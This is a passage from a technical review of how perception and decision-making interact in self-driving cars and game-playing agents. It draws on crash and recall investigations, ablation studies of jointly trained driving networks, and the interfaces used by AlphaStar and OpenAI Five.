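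A replay with the true state would therefore have produced a safe action, whereas the logged messages produced an unsafe one. The fault lay upstream of the policy, in perception and in how the interface represented its output. The track was out of date or wrong. At 19 mph, a car travels about 2.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so even a slightly old position can put a person on the wrong side of the bumper. The system then reduced this unreliable track to one of four answers (front, rear, left or right) and used that answer to choose a manoeuvre.

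A probability would have been more useful, as with the pedestrian at the kerb. With the same losses, 5 for blocking a lane and 1,000 for dragging someone, the car should have stayed still if the risk of dragging someone was above 0.5%. The track had appeared and disappeared over the previous second, so it could hardly have justified more than 99.5% confidence in a side impact.

In the dragging, the collision system treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person, so the missing "pedestrian" label that was so important in Tempe played no part. The label and the position are separate fields, and only the position was wrong.

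The policy also did not use later evidence. A camera on the left side captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. Traction control came on after 3.8 seconds because she was resisting the car's movement. The car stopped only because the uneven wheel movement looked like a mechanical problem. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

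Cruise's dealings with the authorities were a separate failure. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. The law firm that investigated found that Cruise tried to show the full video in those meetings but did not point out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

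Waymo writes its own recall filings, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes them. They are much shorter than these investigations, but several describe what the software reported and what the car did.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards, at an angle, partly in the car's lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of the truck's motion. The software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the vehicle towing it. A chance measurement error is unlikely, because two cars running the same software made the same mistake about the same truck.

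A collision with a utility pole in May 2024 is closer to a pure interface fault. A car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
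- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Perception had detected the pole but passed on a score that made hitting it seem relatively harmless. Such a score moves part of the policy's judgement into the perception module, like the "stepping out" message in the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb. Unlike an ordinary perception error, an error in this score can occur even when the object's position is perfect, so a test that matches boxes to labels would count the pole as a success.

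In Waymo's 2025 school bus recall, an update to one part of the software made an old rule dangerous. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, but some then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a rule against getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The rule had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, but a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as impeding the bus, and the old rule then made the car move. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, and no collisions.

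In this case, the prediction went into a rule that its designers had written for different predictions. The message format hadn't changed, so a format check would have found nothing wrong.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) suggests that the perception output included the danger and the uncertainty about it, and that the policy chose the wrong response. Correcting the perception output would have made little difference, since it was already right.

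According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a policy fault and the second a perception fault, and Waymo's filing leaves open which was responsible. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 entries between 11 April and 18 May, six around Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay area. Replaying each entry with the construction zone marked correctly would show how many were due to each fault.

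### Signs in the logs

Ordinary error reports don't reveal these faults. Uber's software recorded no sensor or system failure on the Tempe trip, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. Engineers have to look for patterns in the messages instead.

| Fault | Sign in the logs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost history | An object's speed or age resets while its position changes smoothly | Tempe: each new label |
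| Missing category | An object's label keeps switching, or the object keeps departing from its predicted path | Tempe: crossing away from a crosswalk; Phoenix: the towed pickup |
| Stale data | The last good measurement is older than the event it has to explain | San Francisco: the pedestrian's track |
| False certainty | The message gives one answer while the detections behind it come and go, or one score that hides a serious risk | San Francisco: the side impact; Phoenix: the pole |
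| Wrong default | The same action or prediction follows whenever the software is unsure | Tempe: "other" means stationary; the flooded road: slow down but continue |
| Delaying filter | The hazard message is correct, but the response comes a fixed time later | Tempe: the one-second pause |
| Changed meaning | An update to one part changes the action on an old recording, although the rule behind the action is the same | School buses |

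Most of these signs also appear on drives where nothing goes wrong. A program can search a fleet's logs for every object that moved less than a metre between two readings but lost its recorded speed. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the software had probably relabelled pedestrians many times as they crossed at a safe distance.

Engineers need a second source of information to recognise some signs. A low damage score looks normal until somebody compares it with a photograph of the pole. To recognise false certainty, they need the detections behind the message, so the log has to store those as well as the final object list.

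### The repairs and how well they worked

Uber made the most direct repairs. It changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the label changed, and to allow a pedestrian anywhere on the road to be assigned the goal of crossing. It also removed the pause and let braking build up four times as fast. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision.

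The simulation is good evidence for the new software as a whole, but not for each repair. Because the new version labelled her correctly from a distance, the simulation may never have tested what happens when a label changes. Feeding the original sequence of labels to the new prediction step would have tested that repair better.

The effect of the braking changes is easier to estimate. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Without the pause, braking under the old limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. A faster build-up of braking would have reduced it to about 23 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. An impact at that speed is much less likely to kill, but only an earlier prediction could have prevented the collision. Uber reported that removing the pause did not increase false alarms, though its cars were then driving at no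 more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. In a summary published by NHTSA, the company says the collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit two weeks earlier, so the company could not use driverless trips there to show that the repair worked.

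Waymo updated its software within about a month of the pickup collisions. After the pole collision, it changed how the software responds to poles and added missing hard road edges to the map. Repairing both makes sense because either fix could have prevented the collision, so a future error in only the software or the map need not cause another. The filings include no test results, and a period without similar collisions would prove little, since Waymo called the towed-pickup situation exceptionally rare.

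Waymo first responded to the flooded-road problem by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a final repair. This changed neither perception nor the policy. It later took a similar approach to freeways. Waymo decided on the construction-zone recall in June 2026, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo stopped all freeway trips and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company said that none of the eleven incidents involved a collision or injury. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent repair.

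The school bus repair has been tested the longest on public roads. By 17 November 2025, every affected car had new software that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

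This fault differs from the one Waymo had repaired. The car had stopped correctly, but a remote worker's wrong answer then overrode what its sensors could still detect. One remedy would be to weigh the worker's answer against the camera images, so that a single "No" could not cancel a stop while a stop arm was in view.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had worked. The agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the repair was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The repair may still have removed the original fault. Waymo could check by replaying the recordings from September 2025 on the new software, but that would not show how many other faults cause a car to pass a stopped bus.

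## Deciding whether to train the two halves together

Engineers can replay a crash with a corrected message only if they can write the true state in the interface's format. Many newer systems don't allow this, because their developers train perception and policy together and the two parts exchange learned numbers instead of object lists. But training them together lets perception adapt to what the policy needs.

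### How an error in the path reaches perception

In a cascade, training adjusts the perception parameters θ to reduce a perception loss, which measures the mismatch between the estimated state and the labels. Joint training adds a planning loss, measured at the far end of the system:

total loss = L_plan(π_φ(f_θ(o)), a) + λ × L_perception(f_θ(o), s)

Here a is the expert's action or path, and λ sets how much the labels count. The planning loss changes perception through the chain rule:

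∂L_plan/∂θ = ∂L_plan/∂â × ∂â/∂ŝ × ∂ŝ/∂θ

where â is the system's own action. The middle factor measures how much the action changes when the estimated state changes. Suppose that a one-metre error in the distance to the parked van changes the planned speed by 0.4 metres per second, while the same error for a car parked far behind changes nothing. A loss based on labels penalises both errors equally, but the planning loss corrects only the first. It can also preserve unlabelled clues, such as the feet under the van, but only if the recorded drivers reacted to them.

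Joint training works only if small changes in the perception estimate produce small changes in the action. If the software deletes every detection with a confidence below 0.3, raising a pedestrian's confidence from 0.20 to 0.21 has no effect on the path, so training gets no signal to raise it. Jointly trained systems therefore usually pass continuous features from perception to decision-making. Most also keep the perception loss, because a scene has dozens of labelled boxes but only one expert path.

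### UniAD

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced UniAD, the design that most later work builds on or criticizes. It turns images from several cameras into an overhead grid of features. Four modules track road users, map the lanes, predict where each road user will go, and predict which patches of ground will be occupied. The planner then produces a path. The modules pass one another *queries*, which are vectors of learned numbers that each represent something like a vehicle or a lane line. A query can hold more information than a bounding box, such as hints about what a driver is about to do.

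The team trained tracking and mapping for 6 rounds, then all the modules together for 20, because this was more stable than training everything at once from the start. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's slides on the system, shows that the network that produces the overhead features was frozen in the second stage. The planning error therefore adjusted the tracking and mapping modules but not the part that interprets the images.

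Hu and colleagues tested versions of the system open-loop on nuScenes recordings, comparing each planned path with the human driver's path and with the positions of other road users.

| Version | Average distance from the human path | Paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the other modules | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, with separate outputs from shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
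| Tracking, mapping and motion prediction feed the planner | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| Occupancy prediction added | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Training all the tasks side by side was worse than training the planner alone, but connecting them improved the planned paths. Tracking and lane-mapping accuracy barely changed between the separate and connected versions, so the improvement did not come from perception that matched the labels more closely.

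Some of the improvement in the last row may come from a hand-designed step that runs after planning and shifts UniAD's path away from ground it predicts will be occupied. In another test by Hu and colleagues, this correction lowered the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because no version had a planner trained on top of finished, frozen tracking and mapping modules.

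### Which connections matter

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) corrected the usual collision test before examining UniAD's components. That test drew the car as a box that didn't turn with it, on a grid of half-metre cells. Under it, even the human drivers' recorded paths "collided" 0.38% of the time, about as often as UniAD's best version in the table above. With a rotating box and finer cells, the human drivers' rate fell to zero.

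On the repaired test, which was still open-loop, UniAD's paths had a collision rate of 0.40%. The rate fell to 0.30% without the connection from mapping to motion prediction, to 0.16% without the run-time correction, and to 0.13% without either. The correction was causing collisions, partly by producing zigzag paths near groups of objects, although it had earlier seemed to prevent them.

The team then measured how much worse the planner performs with a readable interface. They removed the planner's access to the overhead features and gave it one source of information at a time, either as a finished output that a person could read or as the learned features behind that output.

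| Source of information | Collisions with readable output | Collisions with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Road users | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Road map | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Occupied ground | 1.85% | 0.38% |

With only a command such as "turn left", the rate was 5.88%. Learned features did far better than boxes or maps in every row. But a real object-level interface would carry road users, lanes and occupied ground together, and the planner never received all three in this test.

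When the planner could use the overhead features directly, it didn't need the other modules' outputs, but it still needed those modules during training. Leaving out motion prediction raised collisions from 0.20% to 0.60% and the share of paths that left the road from 0.32% to 4.05%. The planner never received motion predictions, but learning to make them had shaped the shared features. Weng and colleagues' final design therefore trains all the modules in parallel. In the car, engineers can switch off everything except the image network and the planner, which makes the system 2.8 times as fast as UniAD.

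In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) use perception similarly, as a teacher that shapes the image features during training but isn't used while driving. This improved all six driving models they tried, by 1.4 points out of 100 for one and 1.0 for another.

### What the open-loop results are worth

These ablations rely on a weak test. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) describes a network that receives only data on the car's own motion, without images, yet matches the best systems on the standard nuScenes measures.

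Most driving in nuScenes is straight ahead, so a network can do well by continuing whatever the car is already doing. Weng and colleagues found that such a network collided less often than UniAD over all scenes (0.20% against 0.40%), but six times as often in turns and lane changes.

A system whose planned paths are closer to an expert's can still do worse in closed-loop tests, where it controls the car. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniAD's paths were on average 0.73 metres from the expert's, while those of TCP-traj, a version of an older system, were 1.70 metres away. But in the Bench2Drive simulation, UniAD completed 16% of routes successfully and TCP-traj completed 30%, though TCP-traj had the advantage of learning from an expert's internal features.

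### A strong design from 2026

*UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets planning influence perception while the car is driving, not only in training. It starts each cycle with 1,024 rough guesses: 900 for road users, 100 for map elements and 24 for the car's own path. It adds random noise to all of them and trains one network to remove it, a method known as *diffusion*. In each of two refinement steps, every guess can draw on all the others. A likely path can help fill in a lane edge hidden behind the van, and the lane edge can then help correct the path.

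The ablation used NAVSIM, in which the other traffic moves as it was recorded. NAVSIM measures collisions and progress instead of closeness to a human path, but it is still an open-loop test because the plan never changes what the cameras see.

| How the system produces its outputs | Separate perception and planning | Unified |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates for both | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Diffusion for the path only | 86.7 | 89.5 |
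| Diffusion for both | – | 90.2 |

Unifying the two parts added 2.8 to 4.4 points. Zhao and colleagues count UniAD as "separate" even though its parts train together, so the table measures the effect of exchanging information between the parts more than the effect of a shared loss. The sub-scores for the 86.7 version are also identical to those the paper lists for a different published system, which leaves some doubt about how closely matched the versions were.

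In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, UniTeD scored 87.3 and UniAD scored 45.8, but the two differ in far more than how their parts are connected. HiP-AD, an earlier unified design without diffusion, scored 86.8. All three scored below PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the true state and scored 97.0. *nuCarla* (2025) had already reported that none of the end-to-end systems it compared matched PDM-Lite.

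### Tests that isolate joint training

The cleanest test of joint training is to stop the planning error from reaching the perception half while changing nothing else. *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on a network that predicts the image features of the next four seconds and uses them to help plan a path. The system scored 88.6 on NAVSIM when the planning error could not reach the image encoder and 89.9 when it could. Retraining with different random seeds changed the score by only about 0.1, so the 1.3-point gain is probably real.

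The average error in predicting future features rose from 6.07 to 7.64. We would expect this from the theory of joint training, since the encoder gave up some general accuracy and the plans improved. The errors are not strictly comparable across versions, though, because the features being predicted also changed.

*DA-WAM* (2026) reports the same comparison for four sizes of image encoder, again on NAVSIM. Training the encoder with the planner beat freezing it at every size, by 1.9 to 6.4 points, though each result comes from a single run. But in *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (2026), a planner scored 93.5 with a frozen encoder pretrained on other data and 91.7 with its own jointly trained encoder. This shows that a better starting encoder can help more than joint training, but not that freezing itself helps, because the two encoders were different networks.

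All three results are open-loop, and NAVSIM has become a poor measure of how well the best systems drive. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the first camera-based system to score higher on NAVSIM than recorded human driving, which scores 94.8, but the same system scored only 24.7 out of 100 in closed-loop driving on the hard tier of HUGSIM. There is little closed-loop evidence on training order. In the small test from *Learning from All Vehicles* described earlier, training perception first worked much better than training both halves at once, so introducing a shared loss too early can hurt performance.

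### Old planners on jointly trained perception

The best closed-loop comparison so far keeps the perception half of a jointly trained system and replaces its planner. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, froze UniAD and connected 16 textbook planners to its readable outputs: detected objects, their predicted paths, and a mask of the drivable road. Each planner combined a way of finding a route around obstacles with a way of choosing speeds. None used a detailed map or was tuned on HUGSIM, where they were tested.

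Nine of the 16 textbook planners drove better than UniAD's planner. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. In 80 scenarios with a car standing in or near the road, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. UniAD's planner could use everything the textbook planners received, plus the internal features, so a lack of information does not explain its crashes.

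UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test can't show whether perception or planning was at fault. Finding out would require another run using the cars' true positions.

The textbook planners had weaknesses that came from the interface. They left the route more often in turns, because the road mask often omitted the branch the car was supposed to take. They also did no better than UniAD against cars that steered at them, because UniAD's predictions didn't include this. The simulator added cars but no pedestrians, and didn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. UniAD dates from 2023, and several newer learned systems score higher than 41.8.

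Look's result seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that readable outputs greatly increase collisions, probably because the tests differed in two ways. Look's planners received objects and road together and were tested by driving, whereas Weng and colleagues compared planned paths with recordings. Neither test included perception trained without any planning loss. The TerraTransfer++ comparison described earlier did, and its cascade performed much worse, but the cascade's policy had never been trained on detection errors.

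### The case for joint training

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, made the best-known industrial case for training the two halves together after a conference talk in October 2025. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises his argument. He argues that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined. Nobody can list in advance everything a decision might need, and passing every uncertainty through the whole system is hard. Training from the controls back to the cameras removes the need for such a list. This is a practical version of the argument from lost information.

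Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that Tesla had used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult". In one of Elluswamy's examples, a car must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane gives the wrong answer when the road ahead is visibly empty, and engineers can't write an exception for every case like this.

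The best reply to the argument from judgement is that it supports *learning* the policy, not training it together with perception. A policy can learn from human drivers when to cross into the oncoming lane even if it receives only lists of numbers, as ChauffeurNet's policy learned from drawings. The puddle is a better example for the first argument, because an object list probably has no field for a puddle's depth or for how much of the oncoming lane the cameras can see. Engineers would have to think of both fields before they could add them.

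Joint training also needs recordings that show the right reaction. If drivers in the data rarely encountered feet visible under a van, training on the planning error does little to teach perception to keep that detail, whereas a labelling team could add a thousand such images. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers train perception alone on its large labelled datasets, and train prediction and planning together, where data is scarcer and joint training helps more.

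### The case for a readable interface

Mobileye, whose founders made the sample-complexity argument discussed earlier, is the most prominent defender of the other side. The company calls its product a "compound AI system". *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), a post on an investors' forum, describes this as a modular design in which some modules are networks trained as a whole. Because the modules are separate, Mobileye can place restrictions between them, such as a minimum distance that no learned part can override.

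If perception produces readable outputs, engineers can find out whether a car that hit a van had detected it, and they can measure perception against labels before any car drives. A separate program can also reject a planned path that conflicts with the detected objects. McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* says jointly trained modules have the first two of these advantages because their intermediate outputs remain visible, but that the interfaces can still lose information.

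But an output that engineers can see may not affect what the system does. In Weng and colleagues' design, engineers can switch off the object display and the car will plan exactly the same path. If that car hits a van that appears on the display, they can't use the display to explain the crash. Conversely, Hu and colleagues show a case in which UniAD's tracker missed an object but the planned path remained reasonable. An engineer who measured only the tracker would have predicted a failure, but the planner also used the overhead features.

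Engineers can test whether the planner relies on the readable output by deleting a van from that output, leaving the other features unchanged, and recomputing the path. If the path stays the same, the output is a by-product. They can make it useful again by forcing all information through the readable interface, which lowers performance. Or they can keep the richer features and use the readable output only to check the finished path, which works whether or not the planner used it. The second option reduces performance less, but the check shares its cameras and image network with the planner, so both can miss the same pedestrian. A check that uses lidar or radar and separately trained software avoids some of these shared errors.

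A narrower interface between perception and planning may help even when the two are trained together. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports that compressing the perception features before they reach the planner made closed-loop driving substantially more robust.

### What the companies build

Tesla has gone furthest in removing the boundary between perception and decision-making. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network that runs from the cameras to the controls. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page about a talk by Elluswamy, describes a system that uses only cameras, without radar, lidar or detailed maps. Understanding AI reports that Wayve, a British company, also trains a single network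 for the whole driving task and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities.

Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. The company's recall filings, such as the one about school buses, show that structured predictions and explicit rules still affected how the cars drove in 2025. The filings don't describe how Waymo trains these parts, so we can't tell from them whether errors in the planned path are also used to train perception.

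Nvidia supplies tools and models to carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz. Its Alpamayo 1.5 model produces a driving path and a text explaining its reasoning. The text is easier to read than a list of bounding boxes, but even a plausible explanation may not be the actual reason the model chose the path.

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, is labelled end-to-end but still partly separates perception from decision-making. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a version adapted for a closed-loop driving competition. A network trained on driving chooses the path, but the speed depends on an explicit estimate of the vehicle ahead and a layer of rules. The developers applied their new training only to steering, where most of the failures were.

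### Autoware's roadmap

The open-source driving project Autoware plans to move from its traditional software in four steps. *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes each step and how much of it exists in version 2.0.0.

| Step | Design | In version 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Perception and hand-written planning | The default |
| 1 | A learned planner that receives objects, traffic lights and a map | Available as an option |
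| 2 | Learned perception and learned planning, with a defined interface | Not available as a complete system |
| 3 | One network with no explicit perception or planning modules | One model included, but off by default; others under separate development |
| 4 | The single network plus separate safety perception and a "safety guardian" | Not available; a related path checker exists but is off by default |

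In Step 2 of Autoware's roadmap, developers could train the whole system together, but perception's outputs must still meet the planner's stated requirements. Autoware expects this constraint to make debugging and testing easier. Step 3 removes the constraint so the network can use features nobody specified, but Autoware acknowledges that such a network is hard to debug and validate.

Step 4 brings back a structured state as a check. Separate perception software, which may use lidar and radar, looks for obstacles, and the guardian compares them with the network's planned path. If the network failed to react to a pedestrian in fog, the guardian could still intervene. But a guardian that brakes for every false detection would make the car unsafe to follow. Uber's engineers had added their one-second pause to avoid the same problem.

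### Why safety records can't settle it

Kapse notes a shortage of research that compares the two approaches directly. Comparing companies is a poor substitute, because their services differ in other ways too. Waymo and Tesla, for example, both began robotaxi services in Austin, Texas, in 2025. Waymo's cars had lidar and radar as well as cameras, and drove without anyone at the wheel in an area that the company expanded in stages. Tesla's had only cameras, and started with a safety employee in the passenger seat and remote staff who could watch and intervene. Tesla said in early 2026 that its Austin cars no longer carried a safety driver, so its own record covers two kinds of supervision.

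Human supervision alone can hide a large difference in how safely two fleets' software drives. Suppose two fleets each have one crash per million kilometres, but only the second has supervisors, who prevent nine out of ten crashes its software would otherwise cause. Without them, the second fleet would crash ten times as often as the first. Easier streets, better maps or an extra sensor can also distort the comparison.

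Comparing one company's cars before and after a redesign removes some of these differences. Tesla delivered version 12 to existing cars as a software update, so their sensors stayed the same. But the update both removed the interface and replaced hand-written rules with a learned policy, so either could have caused a change in the crash rate.

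## Applying the separation to game agents

Perception's contribution is easier to isolate in video games than in robotaxi fleets because a game program stores the exact position and condition of everything in its world. A designer can pass these facts directly to the policy, skipping perception, or make the agent work from the screen.

### Reading the state or reading the screen

The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory and draws a picture of about 33,600 pixels. In a game like Pong, a few of those bytes record where the ball and the paddles are. An agent that reads them doesn't need vision, but someone has to work out which bytes they are separately for each game.

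Newer games often have a programming interface that supplies the same kind of facts with labels attached. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, used one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times as much computing power.

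The game's memory also holds facts that a player isn't supposed to know, such as the location of the opponent's army. An interface for a game agent therefore has to withhold information as well as supply it. An agent that reads the screen avoids this problem and can play a game without help from the game's developer. However, it first has to learn to recognize what the screen shows.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

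The two best-known agents of 2019 both read the game state. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds a base and commands an army in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its interface in detail in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | A list of up to 512 units with their type, owner, position, health and other attributes, plus a coarse map | About 16,000 numbers, mostly about up to 189 units |
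| Hidden from it | Enemy units that its own units can't see, and most details of enemy units outside a movable camera view | Enemy units that its own team can't see |
| Delay | About 110 milliseconds to respond to an observation, and 370 on average until the next one | 167 to 267 milliseconds to react to something new |
| Limit on actions | 22 in any five seconds | 7.5 a second for each character |
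| Hand-written parts | None | Buying and swapping items, choosing which abilities to improve, and controlling the courier that delivers items |
| Changes to the game | None | 17 of 117 characters, and no items that let a player control several units |

AlphaStar had to use an action to move its camera. It also chose when to observe the game next, sometimes several seconds ahead, so a surprise attack could begin between observations.

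Both interfaces also did some of the work that a human player must do. AlphaStar received the exact time until a visible enemy could fire again, and its list included units hidden behind other units on the screen. OpenAI Five received the time until an incoming projectile would land. When an enemy character walked out of sight, OpenAI Five's input kept the character's last known details and the time since it was last seen. A human player has to remember these details, and a car's perception module has to keep track of a pedestrian who walks behind a van in the same way.

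In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or about 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's official server and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

### Whether these wins are comparable with human play

The dispute began with an earlier version of AlphaStar, which won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018. That version had looser limits on its actions and no camera limit, so it could watch the whole map at once. Critics objected to this, and also pointed out that counts of actions per minute are misleading, because professionals press many keys that have no effect, while the software's fastest bursts came in battles and it never misclicked. A prototype with a camera limit then lost one game to one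 of the same professionals, but it had trained for less time and played only that game against him.

Some experienced players replied that speed of thought is a large part of skill at StarCraft. They argued that decision speed limits professionals, since professionals can move their fingers faster than they do in a real game.

Vinyals and colleagues set the later limits with professional players. One of the players, Dario Wünsch, who was also a member of the team and an author of the paper, wrote that the agent's control was excellent but that it "doesn't feel superhuman". The limit of 22 actions in five seconds is hard to interpret. It equals 264 actions a minute, but the game's own counter, which counts differently, recorded peaks above 600.

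The paper's tests are better evidence. An early version of the agent, trained only to imitate human players, beat the built-in "Elite" opponent in 96% of games without the camera limit and 87% with it, so seeing everything at once was an advantage. But raising the limit on actions made the agent worse, possibly because it spent its training on perfecting small battles instead of learning new strategies. Berner and colleagues say they don't believe their interface biased the comparison with humans much, but they report no similar test.

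The two sides are partly answering different questions. These wins are good evidence that a learned policy can choose strong actions when it receives an accurate state. They don't show that a machine can play from the screen image with a mouse, as a person does, because neither agent played that way.

### Agents that learned from pixels

Other agents of the period learned from the screen. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent received the last few screen images and the score, and used the same network design for dozens of games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the usual benchmark for such work uses one emulator and one set of actions for every game. In 2019, DeepMind's agents for capture the flag in Quake III learned from a first-person view and the points scored. They had to find opponents and flags in the picture, whereas AlphaStar received a list of units.

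Researchers have tried both approaches in the racing game Gran Turismo. In 2021, the strongest agents used precise measurements from the game. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) replaced some of those measurements with features from screen images, and their agent matched expert human drivers. In 2022, Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy beat the best humans both alone on the track and against opponents. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) reported superhuman lap times from an agent that used only images and other information available from the car itself.

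A year later, *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) described an agent that raced against others using a camera view, onboard sensors, and a memory of the track and of opponents it could no longer see. It consistently beat the game's built-in drivers.

Their agent still used the exact state during training, but in a way that avoids one fault of copying a teacher. A second network, the *critic*, receives the positions of all the cars and estimates how well each action will turn out. The driving network never receives those positions and doesn't copy anyone's actions. It learns to choose the action that the critic rates highest on average across situations the driving network can't tell apart. In the earlier example of the parked van, a policy trained this way should learn to slow down, whereas the student that copied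 a fully informed teacher almost always kept its speed.

AlphaStar's training used the same method, with a critic that also received the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, the agent won 82% of games when trained with this extra information and 22% when trained without it.

### Sokoban with a robot body

Unlike these projects, *Beyond Tabula-Rasa* (Karkus, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each half of a split system contributed. It used the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a maze and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the study's physical version of the game, a simulated ball-shaped robot rolls through a three-dimensional maze. The robot has access to its own position but sees the maze only through a first-person camera.

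The team divided the work among three learned modules:

- The perception module combines successive images into a 10-by-10 map of walls, boxes and targets.
- The planner receives only the map and chooses to move north, east, south or west, or to stay.
- The controller turns that instruction into motor forces and signals when the move is complete.

The researchers trained the controller first, then the planner, then perception. While the planner was learning, the simulator supplied the true map. The finished system then had four minutes to solve each of 512 new mazes. The easy mazes had one box and the hard ones had four.

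| What the system used | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect instructions, learned controller | 100% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| True map, learned planner and controller | 100% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| All three modules learned | 90.2% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

On hard mazes, the controller's failures lowered performance by 5.7 percentage points, the planner's by another 12.5 and perception's by another 3.1, though this last drop is small enough to be chance. On easy mazes, perception's failures lowered performance by 9.8 points, perhaps because the modules had trained only on hard mazes and the easy ones were unfamiliar.

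An undivided network with the same inputs solved none of the hard mazes, and the best of several variants solved 1.5%. An undivided network trained only on easy mazes solved 99% of those but 0.4% of the hard ones. Even with a camera looking down on the whole maze, an undivided network solved only 27.9%. Adding the true map and an extra reward for reaching neighbouring squares raised this to 77.0%.

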